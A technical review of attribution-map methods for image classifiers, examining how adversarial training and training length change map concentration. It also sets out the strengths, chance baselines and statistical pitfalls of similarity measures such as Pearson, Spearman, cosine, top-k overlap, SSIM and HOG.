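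According to Bhusal and colleagues, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani et al., 2020) followed earlier observations that robust networks' maps looked cleaner, and used the Gini index to show that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training produces sparser maps. The paper's theory covers simple models of the form $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$, where $h$ is an activation function and $w$ is the weight vector. The gradient of such a model is $h'(w \cdot x)\,w$, a multiple of $w$ for every image. The Integrated Gradients map is proportional to the pixel-by-pixel product of $w$ and $x - x'$. In both cases, sparse weights produce sparse maps. The argument does not carry over directly to deep networks, because no single weight vector determines their maps.

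Lunk and colleagues extend the theory by one layer. The starting point is what an attacker can achieve with a small change $\delta$ to the image. To a first approximation, the output changes by $\sum_i \delta_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which changes the output by

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| = \epsilon\, \lVert \nabla f \rVert_1$$

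A model that resists these attacks must have a gradient with a small $\ell_1$ norm. If the bound is on the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead (an $\ell_2$ attack), the same reasoning gives $\epsilon \lVert \nabla f \rVert_2$.

An L1 penalty favours sparse solutions. Suppose a model with two weights fits the data whenever $1.1\,w_1 + w_2 = 2.2$, so the first feature is slightly more useful than the second. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is $(2, 0)$, which uses only the first feature, whereas the one with the smallest Euclidean norm is roughly $(1.10, 1.00)$, which uses both almost equally.

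Their theorem makes this precise for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the number of training examples and the width of the layer grow, and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach an optimal classifier. If several classifiers are equally accurate, the networks approach one that minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The proof needs weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to shrink at the same rate as $\epsilon$. The theorem's training objective is a close variant of ordinary adversarial training and matches it only for particular loss functions. No such theorem exists yet for the deep networks that people explain in practice.

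Lunk and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with several values of $\epsilon$ and five seeds for each. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks had a lower average L1 norm, and both thresholded sparsity and Hoyer sparsity rose with $\epsilon$. The results barely varied across seeds. Even a small $\epsilon$ had a clear effect while leaving accuracy close to that of ordinary training, so lost accuracy does not explain the change. Published 50-layer ResNets for ImageNet showed the same trend.

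The lower L1 norm and higher thresholded sparsity would also appear if adversarial training only made every gradient smaller. Hoyer sparsity rules out this explanation because it doesn't depend on scale. In control runs with $\ell_2$ attacks, Lunk and colleagues found that the L1 norm changed but Hoyer sparsity hardly did, and it even fell as $\epsilon$ grew. Varying weight decay in ordinary training, another control, also had very little effect on Hoyer sparsity. The increase in concentration therefore seems specific to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as the theory predicts.

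The size of the effect is a reason for some caution. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training. A map of normally distributed noise would also have a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.20. The ImageNet gradients were also not strictly sparse, since most values were very close to zero but few were exactly zero.

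### Concentration beside stability and faithfulness

Bhusal and colleagues measured several properties of the maps on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). For each dataset they trained an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and they averaged every statistic over 1,000 random test images that all their models for that dataset classified correctly. Relative output stability (ROS) measures how much a map changes, relative to the change in the logits, when the image is altered slightly; lower is better. ROAD is a removal test in which a higher score means that deleting the top-ranked pixels harms the prediction more. Each cell shows the value for ordinary training, then the value for adversarial training.

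| Method and dataset | Gini index | ROS (lower is better) | ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| Gradient, ImageNette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 0.77 → 0.83 | 7.26 → 9.19 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 4.25 → 4.48 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
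| Integrated Gradients, ImageNette | 0.63 → 0.66 | 5.56 → 5.60 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The Gini index rose in every row, but by very different amounts. For plain gradients on ImageNette it rose by only 0.02, with $\epsilon$ set to 1/255 instead of the 0.1 used on the other two datasets. The table doesn't report variation across seeds, so a difference that small might disappear if the networks were retrained. The attribution method affected the index as much as training did. On Fashion-MNIST, switching from gradients to Integrated Gradients raised the ordinary network's Gini index by 0.23, more than adversarial training raised it for either method. The all-zero baseline probably explains part of that increase, because it gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero.

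Adversarial training improved one measure of stability and worsened another. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, the adversarially trained networks' maps stayed more similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, but their ROS values got worse in all six rows. They interpret the worse ROS values as a real drawback of adversarial training, since explanations can change while the output barely does.

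A high ROS may be less worrying than it seems, because two features of the formula could raise it even if the important part of the map were perfectly stable. First, the formula divides the change in each pixel's score by the score itself, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 100%, and one from 1.00 to 1.01 counts as 1%. A concentrated map has many scores near zero and can get a high ROS for that reason alone. Second, the formula divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to keep small.

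To improve ROS, Bhusal and colleagues gave the adversarially trained networks an extra block, which blurs the activations of an early layer, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result back. On Fashion-MNIST, ROS for plain gradients fell from 13.12 to 11.77, while the Gini index stayed almost the same, at 0.73. On ImageNette, a version of the block with a median filter raised the adversarially trained network's Gini index to 0.58, a larger gain than adversarial training itself had produced.

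### Length of training

Researchers rarely consider how the number of training epochs, or passes through the data, affects explanations. Chou came across its effect while studying the Inception crop, a common augmentation that cuts a random rectangle out of each training image. Reducing the rectangle's minimum area allows smaller crops, which makes the augmentation stronger. Chou expected models trained with different crop settings to differ in how concentrated their maps were.

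Chou trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet, with three seeds per setting, for 30 to 300 epochs and with many distributions of crop size. For each of the 50,000 validation images, Chou computed the gradient of the correct class's logit, summed it over the colour channels, set negative values to zero and took the entropy of the result. Chou also computed the entropy of Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation maps on a 14 by 14 grid.

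Average gradient entropy was lower in the maps of models that had trained longer, and it did not correlate with crop size. This pattern held for all three attribution methods in the 450 models trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and generally also in the 72 trained with another optimiser, Scion. Weight decay made no difference.

Entropy ignores scale, so growth in the logits during training does not explain the trend. Accuracy is harder to rule out as a cause, because it rose from 65–71% at 30 epochs to 77–80% at 300. Among the 30-epoch models, however, crop settings alone changed accuracy by about six percentage points without a matching pattern in entropy, which suggests that accuracy is not the whole explanation. Each map also explained the correct class even when the model predicted another, which happened for about a third of the maps from the 30-epoch models and a little over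 a fifth from the 300-epoch models. Repeating the analysis on images that every model classified correctly would show how much this difference affects the trend. Chou offers no explanation for the trend and tested only one architecture on one dataset.

The result makes training length a possible confounder in comparisons of other training settings. Bhusal and colleagues, for example, trained their ImageNette models for up to 200 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so the ordinary and adversarially trained networks may well have trained for different numbers of epochs. Their Gini indices differed least on ImageNette, and some of that difference could come from training length.

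### Whether a more concentrated map is a better explanation

Papers often treat higher concentration as an improvement. One reasonable argument for this is that people can inspect a handful of highlighted regions but not 50,000 faint pixels, so a concise map is easier to use and dispute. Myana and colleagues add that irregular gradients leave small, noisy scores all over the image, including on pixels with little or no evidence for the prediction. Removing this noise makes the remaining attribution more concentrated, so higher concentration can indicate less noise.

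Viewers also prefer concise maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network had produced each map. On a five-point scale, students rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for those with the blurring block. Ratings of whether the map made them trust the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. These ratings measure plausibility, which can be misleading. Students gave higher trust ratings to maps from the adversarially trained network than to those from the ordinary one, although it was about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets in the study. Some participants also described its maps as sharper but incomplete.

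A map can be made more concentrated without revealing anything new about the model. Squaring the scores (8, 4, 2, 1, 0) gives (64, 16, 4, 1, 0) and raises the Gini index from 0.51 to 0.67. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, so a removal test that uses only the ranking would give the same result. When the same method is used for both models, a difference in concentration does come from the models, but it does not necessarily mean a better explanation. A network that recognises gravel by its texture may depend on the whole image, and a faithful map of it will be diffuse. If retraining makes the network depend on one corner, a faithful map will become more concentrated even though the network may have become worse.

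The removal scores in the table fit this separation. The largest rise in the Gini index, from 0.54 to 0.74, came with a slightly lower ROAD score. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNette, the Gini index rose by only 0.03, while the ROAD score rose from 0.33 to 0.40. Six pairs of values are too few to show how the two properties relate in general, and a removal score depends on how the network responds to altered images as well as on the map. Still, these results give little support for using the Gini index as a substitute for a test of faithfulness.

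In one example, Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. Even for these wrong classes, the adversarially trained networks produced sparser and more structured maps than the ordinary network. A concentrated map therefore does not imply that the image contains good evidence for the class.

The Gini index and entropy also can't detect noise in how pixels are arranged, because shuffling all the pixels of a map turns it into visual noise but leaves both values unchanged. Among the methods that Myana and colleagues tested, SmoothGrad had the lowest Gini index on every network, yet its maps were cleaner than those of Integrated Gradients by their noise estimate, which measures abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Across all networks and methods, the rank correlation between a low noise estimate and a high Gini index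 was only 0.36. The noise estimate also depends on scale, so dividing every score by ten improves it by 2 points without changing the heatmap's pattern.

Myana and colleagues use IDGI to argue that a concentrated map can point to the wrong place. Despite its high Gini index, IDGI had the lowest overlap with the object outlines on all six networks. Overlap is the area the highlighted region and the object share, divided by the total area they cover together. On the 101-layer ResNet, it was 0.02 for IDGI and 0.16 for ERIG. They conclude that IDGI places its attribution on a few irregular spikes in the gradient.

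The overlap score alone cannot establish that, because it is low for any small region, wherever the region lies. If an object covers 10,000 pixels and a map highlights only 200 pixels, all of them on the object, the overlap is 0.02. IDGI also scored best of all the methods in both the insertion and deletion tests on that ResNet, which would be surprising if its top pixels were irrelevant. The share of total attribution that falls inside the object, which Rao and colleagues used for their image grids, would distinguish a small region on the object from one beside it.

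## Statistics that compare two maps of the same input

A similarity statistic compares two maps of the same input. Unlike the Gini index and entropy, it can detect that attribution has moved from some features to others.

Researchers who study eye movements also compare maps, checking a heatmap that predicts where people will look against a record of where they did look. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) adapts their statistics, including Pearson correlation, to attribution maps. In the formulas below, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are feature $i$'s scores in the two models' maps, after both maps are prepared in the same way, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the maps' means.

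### Correlation and cosine similarity

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying a map by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so the statistic doesn't reflect differences in overall magnitude. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analysed eight statistics for gaze maps and pointed out that this one is symmetric. A low value therefore can't show whether the second map gained a region or lost one.

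Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two maps. Spearman correlation ignores everything about the scores except their order.

Pearson and Spearman correlation can differ drastically for the same pair of maps. The maps (100, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 1, 2, 3, 4) have a Pearson correlation of 0.999, because the extreme score dominates the sums. Their Spearman correlation is 0, because the other four ranks are reversed. In a photograph, most pixels are background, so Spearman correlation mainly reflects how the two maps order pixels that both treat as unimportant.

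Cosine similarity is the Pearson formula without subtracting the means:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Multiplying a map by a positive constant doesn't change the cosine similarity, but adding a constant does. If each map is divided by the square root of its mean squared score, as Binder and colleagues recommend, the mean squared difference between the maps is exactly $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so the two statistics contain the same information.

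For the map (8, 4, 2, 1, 0) and its mirror image (0, 1, 2, 4, 8), the Spearman correlation is −1. The deviations from the mean are (5, 1, −1, −2, −3) and (−3, −2, −1, 1, 5). Their products sum to −33 and each map's squared deviations sum to 40, so the Pearson correlation is −33/40, or about −0.83. The products of the raw scores sum to 12 and each map's squared scores sum to 85, so the cosine similarity is 12/85, or about +0.14.

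When no score is negative, no product $a_i b_i$ can be negative, so the cosine can't fall below 0, and it reaches 0 only if no feature has a positive score in both maps. The positive cosine therefore doesn't mean that the maps agree slightly. Of all the ways to order the second map's five scores, the mirror image gives the lowest cosine. The average over all orders is 0.53.

For large unrelated maps, the cosine is close to

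$$\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Two independent maps of normally distributed noise centred on zero have a cosine near 0, but their absolute values have a cosine of about $2/\pi$, or 0.64. A cosine of 0.64 between absolute gradient maps may therefore reflect no agreement at all. Other statistics for non-negative maps have the same problem. Bylinskii and colleagues tested histogram intersection, which scales each map to a total of 1 and adds up the smaller of the two scores at every pixel. A uniform map scored 0.33 against the gaze maps, almost the same as a gaze map from a different image (0.34).

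Cosine similarity is safer with signed scores. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) used it for token scores, where positive and negative contributions can cancel. After they randomised the language model's weights, the median cosine was close to zero.

Pearson, Spearman and cosine compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position, so a small bright spot that moves by two pixels can lower them as much as one that moves across the image. Bylinskii and colleagues describe an alternative, the earth mover's distance, which treats one map as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to rearrange them into the other map. Work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves, so a small shift adds little. Finding the minimum takes a lot of computation.

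### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap considers only the most important features. Let $I_k(a)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the highest scores in map $a$. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compare networks that differ only in random aspects of training, and define the overlap as

$$S_k = \frac{|I_k(a) \cap I_k(b)|}{k}$$

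Some papers divide by the size of the union instead, which gives the intersection over union (IoU). If the maps share a fraction $S_k$ of their top features, the union contains $(2 - S_k)k$ features, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{S_k}{2 - S_k}$$

An overlap of 50% is an IoU of 0.33, and an overlap of 10% is an IoU of 0.05. The two forms always rank pairs of maps the same way for a given $k$, but readers can't compare values across papers without knowing which form each paper used.

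The top-2 overlap of the example and its mirror image is 0. Top-k overlap ignores magnitudes, the order within the top $k$ and everything outside it. When computed on absolute scores, it also ignores sign, so a feature counts as shared even if it raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

Ties can make two maps appear to agree more than they do. If Grad-CAM leaves only 5% of the pixels above zero, the top 10% has to include pixels with a score of zero. Software that breaks ties by pixel order tends to pick the same zero-score pixels in both maps and count them as shared.

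### SSIM and HOG correlation

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows at the same position in the two maps. For each window, the code computes the means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, the variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$. It combines them into two factors, one for the means and one for the variances and covariance:

$$M = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_a\mu_b}{C_1 + \mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2}, \qquad V = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{ab}}{C_2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

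The window's SSIM is the product $MV$, and the code averages it over all windows. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero and are usually set to $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible scores.

Unlike the other statistics here, SSIM depends on overall magnitude. If the second map is twice the first, each factor is about 0.8 and SSIM is about 0.64, while the correlations, the cosine and the top-k overlap stay at 1. SSIM takes neighbouring pixels into account, but even a one-pixel shift can lower it considerably if the pattern is fine.

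SSIM gives every window the same weight, including windows throughout which both maps are zero. These windows score 1 because each factor reduces to a constant divided by itself. Two Grad-CAM maps that are zero outside the same 5% of the image would therefore have an SSIM of about 0.95, even if their SSIM inside that area were 0.

HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, describes the edges in an image. "Gradient" here means the change in score between neighbouring pixels of the map, not the model's gradient. At each pixel $p$ the code computes the strength $m(p)$ and direction $\theta(p)$ of this change. It divides the map into square cells and, for each cell $c$ and range of directions $b$, adds up the strengths:

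$$h_{c,b} = \sum_{p \in c,\ \theta(p) \in b} m(p)$$

The code rescales the histograms in groups of neighbouring cells, then joins them into one vector per map. HOG correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two vectors. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used cells of 16 by 16 pixels for HOG and 5-pixel windows for SSIM, with all maps scaled to the range from −1 to 1.

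HOG correlation changes little under small displacements, because an edge that moves within its cell still adds to the same histogram. Overall magnitude also has little effect. The usual version treats opposite gradient directions as equal, so a map and its negative have a HOG correlation of 1. The statistic is therefore unsuitable for detecting whether evidence for a class has turned into evidence against it.

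### How similar unrelated maps are

A similarity value means little unless we know what two unrelated maps would score. For top-$k$ overlap, this chance level is $k/d$, where $d$ is the total number of features. If the second map's top $k$ features are a random selection from all $d$, each of the first map's top $k$ features has a probability of $k/d$ of being among them. The expected number of shared features is therefore $k \cdot k/d$, and dividing by $k$ gives an expected overlap of $k/d$.

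At the top-10% threshold, $k/d$ is 0.1, so a 10% overlap means no agreement beyond chance. At the top-25% threshold, the same is true of a 25% overlap. The corrected value

$$\frac{S_k - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical selections, which makes different thresholds easier to compare. An overlap of 24% at the top-5% threshold and one of 40% at the top-25% threshold both have a corrected value of 0.2.

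The expected overlap depends on the ratio of $k$ to $d$ and not on the number of features. The spread around it does depend on the number of features. Under random selection, the standard deviation of the overlap is

$$\frac{1 - k/d}{\sqrt{d-1}}$$

The table shows the results of both formulas for four of the datasets in the study by Apicella and colleagues, using 10% of the number of features, rounded to a whole number.

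| Dataset | Features | Top 10% | Expected overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (simulated signals) | 21 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 617 | 62 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 307 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The formula implies that unrelated maps are more likely to reach a high overlap by chance when the top 10% contains fewer features. Apicella and colleagues suggest the opposite, that incidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% contains about 307 features there and only a handful in the tabular datasets. On Waveform, almost one in five pairs of unrelated maps would share at least one of their top two features, for an overlap of 50% or more. The same overlap on CIFAR-10 would be about 25 standard deviations above chance. Unrelated CIFAR-10 maps may still overlap by more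 than 10%, but for reasons other than the number of features.

Correlations also vary more by chance when the maps have fewer features. If the features of one map are shuffled at random, the expected Spearman correlation is 0 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of features. The standard deviation is 0.004 for 50,176 pixels but 0.41 for seven tokens. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that rank correlations varied more for text than for images, and one of their example sentences has only six words, so chance probably accounts for part of the difference.

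Unlike random selections, real maps are smooth, favour the centre of the image, and contain the image's edges.

Smoothness widens the spread of the overlap without raising its expected value. If a map highlights one connected region that is equally likely to cover any part of the image, each pixel still has probability $k/d$ of being in the top $k$, but neighbouring pixels enter or leave the top $k$ together. A Grad-CAM map with 7 by 7 cells behaves like a map with 49 features, so the standard deviation at the top-10% threshold is about 0.13 instead of 0.004. A high overlap on a single image is therefore weak evidence, although averaging over many images reduces the spread.

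A shared centre bias raises the expected overlap, and averaging does not remove this effect. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) notes that important objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre. Suppose both models' top 10% of pixels always lies in the central quarter of the image. Each of the first map's top pixels then has a 40% chance of also being in the second map's top 10%, even if the two maps are otherwise unrelated. More generally, if feature $i$ is in the top $k$ with probability $p_i$ under one model and $q_i$ under the other, the expected overlap of unrelated maps is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i q_i$. This exceeds $k/d$ when $p_i$ and $q_i$ tend to be high at the same positions.

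A researcher can estimate this effect by comparing the first model's map of one image with the second model's map of a different image, and averaging over many such pairs. Bylinskii and colleagues did the equivalent with human gaze maps for 300 photographs. Gaze maps of two different photographs had an average Pearson correlation of 0.20. A blurred spot in the middle of the image, the same for every photograph, correlated at 0.38 with the gaze maps. One viewer's gaze map correlated at 0.53 with the whole group's map of the same photograph. These values are for human gaze and can't be transferred to attribution maps, but they show how much similarity can arise without any information about the particular image.

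*Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) describes a different correction, which divides each map by the model's average map to remove whatever the model highlights on every image. The division can magnify noise where the average is close to zero.

Corrections based on other images can also remove too much. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns that a common correction of this kind for gaze maps may penalise correct predictions. If two models both rely on the object, and the object is in the centre of nearly every photograph, their maps of different photographs will also overlap. Subtracting that overlap would remove genuine agreement, so a paper should report the raw similarity next to the baseline.

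A baseline that compares maps of different images misses the similarity that edges cause, because the images don't share edges. Adebayo and colleagues explain this similarity with a one-layer network that has a single 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform region, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different units are active, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map. Two such networks with unrelated random filters can therefore both outline the same objects.

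Methods that multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, can also increase the overlap between two maps more directly. If 80% of an image is black and the baseline is black too, those pixels score exactly zero in both maps. The top 10% of each map then lies within the remaining 20% of the pixels, so two models with completely random gradients would have an expected overlap of 50%. One check is to compare each model's map with a map of the same image that contains no information about either model, such as the output of an edge detector.

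Random noise makes a poor baseline because it has none of these properties. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, and each statistic they used (signed and absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation) averaged within 0.002 of zero. The statistics should be near zero for unrelated maps, but a similarity of 0.2 between two real maps can be far above the noise level and still reflect only the centre bias.

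### Why noisy methods have a low SSIM

Chance similarity can make two models look more alike than they are, and noise in the attribution method can make them look less alike. Binder and colleagues prove the effect of noise for SSIM, assuming that the covariance between the two maps' windows is not negative. They hold the means fixed, and their proof also treats the variances as fixed.

The factor of SSIM that contains the means doesn't depend on the covariance. The other factor increases with the covariance, so it is smallest when $\sigma_{ab} = 0$. The factor with the means is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_a\mu_b| \le \mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2$. It follows that uncorrelated maps have the lowest absolute SSIM, and that this value is at most

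$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}$$

If the scores range from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is 0.0009. For windows in which both maps have a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.04, so uncorrelated noise produces an SSIM close to zero even though the noise contains no information about the models. If negative covariances are allowed, SSIM can also be zero or negative for other reasons, but noise still gives a value very close to zero.

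If the standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same formula gives a limit of 0.82, which unrelated windows with equal means reach. SSIM can therefore miss noise whose variance is small compared with $C_2$. Dividing a map by one extreme score can make all the other scores so small that SSIM is close to 1 almost everywhere, whatever their pattern.

Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between scaled maps. For Spearman correlation, they assume that the covariance of the ranks is not negative. They also claim that this covariance always has the same sign as the covariance of the scores. That is not true in general, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. For example, (100, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) have a Pearson correlation above 0.99 but a Spearman correlation of −0.14.

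Suppose that two models rely on exactly the same evidence, so their maps contain the same signal, but each map also contains its own independent noise. If $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the signal and $\sigma_N^2$ that of the noise, the Pearson correlation between the maps is

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

The correlation is 0.25 if the noise has three times the variance of the signal and 0.75 if it has a third of the variance, even though the evidence is identical in both cases. A low similarity may therefore come from a noisy method rather than a changed model. Binder and colleagues suggest plain gradients as a likely example, because in common networks they vary from place to place much like random noise.

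Using the same method for both models doesn't fully solve this problem, since training can change the amount of noise. If a training setting makes gradients more irregular, SSIM will fall even if the model still relies on the same parts of the image. A simple check is to add barely visible noise to the image and compare the same model's maps before and after. If their SSIM is only 0.3, an SSIM of 0.3 between two models is no evidence of a change. Comparing models that differ only in their random seed gives another baseline.

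### Choosing statistics for a study

| Statistic | Question it suits | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Do high scores occur in the same places, in similar proportions? | A few extreme scores can determine the result |
| Spearman correlation | Do the maps order all the features alike? | Unimportant background features carry most of the weight |
| Cosine similarity | Do signed scores, such as those for tokens, agree in direction and proportion? | Unrelated non-negative maps can score well above zero |
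| Top-k overlap | Do the maps share their most important features? | The result depends on $k$, and the chance level is $k/d$ or more |
| SSIM | Do the maps have the same local pattern and strength? | Noise lowers it and empty regions raise it |
| HOG correlation | Do the maps contain similar edges in roughly the same places? | It misses reversed signs, and the image's own edges raise it |

Different statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same maps. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers of an image classifier, the signed Spearman correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps fell to about zero almost immediately, while the absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation remained much higher. A reader who saw only the signed correlation would conclude that the maps had changed completely, but one who saw only SSIM would conclude that much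 of their structure had survived. Both would be partly right, because randomisation scrambled the signs but the image still determined where the large scores were.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which carries the image into the Integrated Gradients map. The Spearman correlation after randomisation was close to zero with or without the factor, but SSIM was about twice as high with the factor as without it. Spearman correlation alone would not have shown the factor's effect.

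A study should report at least two statistics with different weaknesses, and choose them before seeing the results. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity make a poor pair because they are identical for maps with a mean of zero. Signed Spearman correlation and top-k overlap of absolute scores complement each other better. If the overlap is well above its baseline but the signed correlation is near zero, the models may use the same regions in different ways. If the correlation is high but the overlap is low, the maps are similar in the background but differ in their most important features.

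## From map pairs to a figure for the whole dataset

A concentration or similarity statistic is weak evidence about the training settings if it comes from a single trained model per setting, even if averaging it over 10,000 test images makes it look precise.

### Why models count for more than images

The data have three layers: training settings, the models trained in each setting, and the inputs mapped for each model. Models in the same setting differ only in their seed. A claim such as "augmentation makes maps more concentrated" is about every model that training with augmentation could produce, and the trained models are only a sample of these. Adding images makes the measurements of the sampled models more precise, but gives no information about how another training run would have turned out.

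For a concentration statistic, the standard error of a setting's average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{mn}}$$

with $m$ models and $n$ images. Here $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of the models' averages across seeds, and $\sigma_I$ is the standard deviation of the image-to-image variation that is particular to one model. Some images simply produce more concentrated maps under every model, but that variation cancels when both settings use the same images.

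In an invented example, the Gini index has $\sigma_M = 0.02$ and $\sigma_I = 0.10$. With one model and 100 images, the standard error is 0.022. Using 10,000 images lowers it only to 0.020, while training four more models and keeping the 100 images lowers it to 0.010. A researcher who has one model and treats its 10,000 images as independent repetitions will calculate a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.001$, which is twenty times too small. With that standard error, two models from the same setting would nearly always differ "significantly".

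The unit of replication is what an experimenter has to repeat. It is the trained model for a claim about a training setting, and the image for a narrower claim about particular models. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its new classifier's maps differ from the old one's needs only those two classifiers and plenty of images.

### The seed baseline

Another reason similarity statistics need several models per setting is that two models that differ only in their seed already have different maps. A low similarity between settings therefore means little until we know the seed baseline, which is how similar the maps are within each setting.

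In an invented example, a researcher trains five models in each of two settings, A and B, all with different seeds. For every pair of models, the researcher computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps of each image and averages over the images. The average is 0.62 for the ten pairs within A, 0.58 for the ten pairs within B, and 0.55 for the 25 pairs with one model from each setting. The two within-setting averages have a mean of 0.60, which serves as the seed baseline, so the shift beyond that baseline is $0.60 - 0.55 = 0.05$. Most of the gap between 0.55 and 1 also exists between models from the same setting, so someone who saw only the 0.55 could overestimate the effect of changing the setting.

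A ratio gives a second view of the same numbers. Suppose each map is the sum of a pattern that all models in the setting share and independent noise from the training run. The correlation within A, $r_A$, is then the shared pattern's portion of the variance, and likewise for $r_B$. If the two settings' patterns correlate at $\rho$, the correlation between settings is $r_{AB} = \rho\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, so

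$$\rho = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A r_B}} = \frac{0.55}{\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.58}} \approx 0.92$$

Psychologists call this formula the correction for attenuation and use it for unreliable tests. By this estimate, the pattern shared by runs in one setting is nearly the same as the pattern shared by runs in the other. The formula is derived for correlations, so it doesn't apply to top-k overlap or SSIM. It also treats everything specific to one run as noise, although two models with different seeds may rely on different evidence.

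The difference and the ratio can lead to different conclusions when one setting is much noisier than the other. If the baselines are 0.80 and 0.40 and the shared patterns are identical, the correlation between settings is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.40} \approx 0.57$. The difference from the average baseline is then 0.03, but the ratio is 1. The training setting has changed only how much the maps vary from run to run.

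### How small a p-value a few models can give

A permutation test checks whether a shift of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. If the setting makes no difference to the maps, the labels A and B are arbitrary. The researcher therefore divides the ten models into two groups of five in every possible way and recomputes the shift for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a shift at least as large as the observed one.

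With $m$ models per setting, there are $\binom{2m}{m}$ ways to assign the labels. Swapping A and B throughout doesn't change the shift, because the formula treats the two settings alike, so only half of these assignments are distinct. The real division is always one of them, so the p-value can't be smaller than $2/\binom{2m}{m}$.

| Models per setting | Pairs within each setting | Pairs between settings | Distinct divisions | Smallest possible p-value |
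|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 126 | 0.008 |

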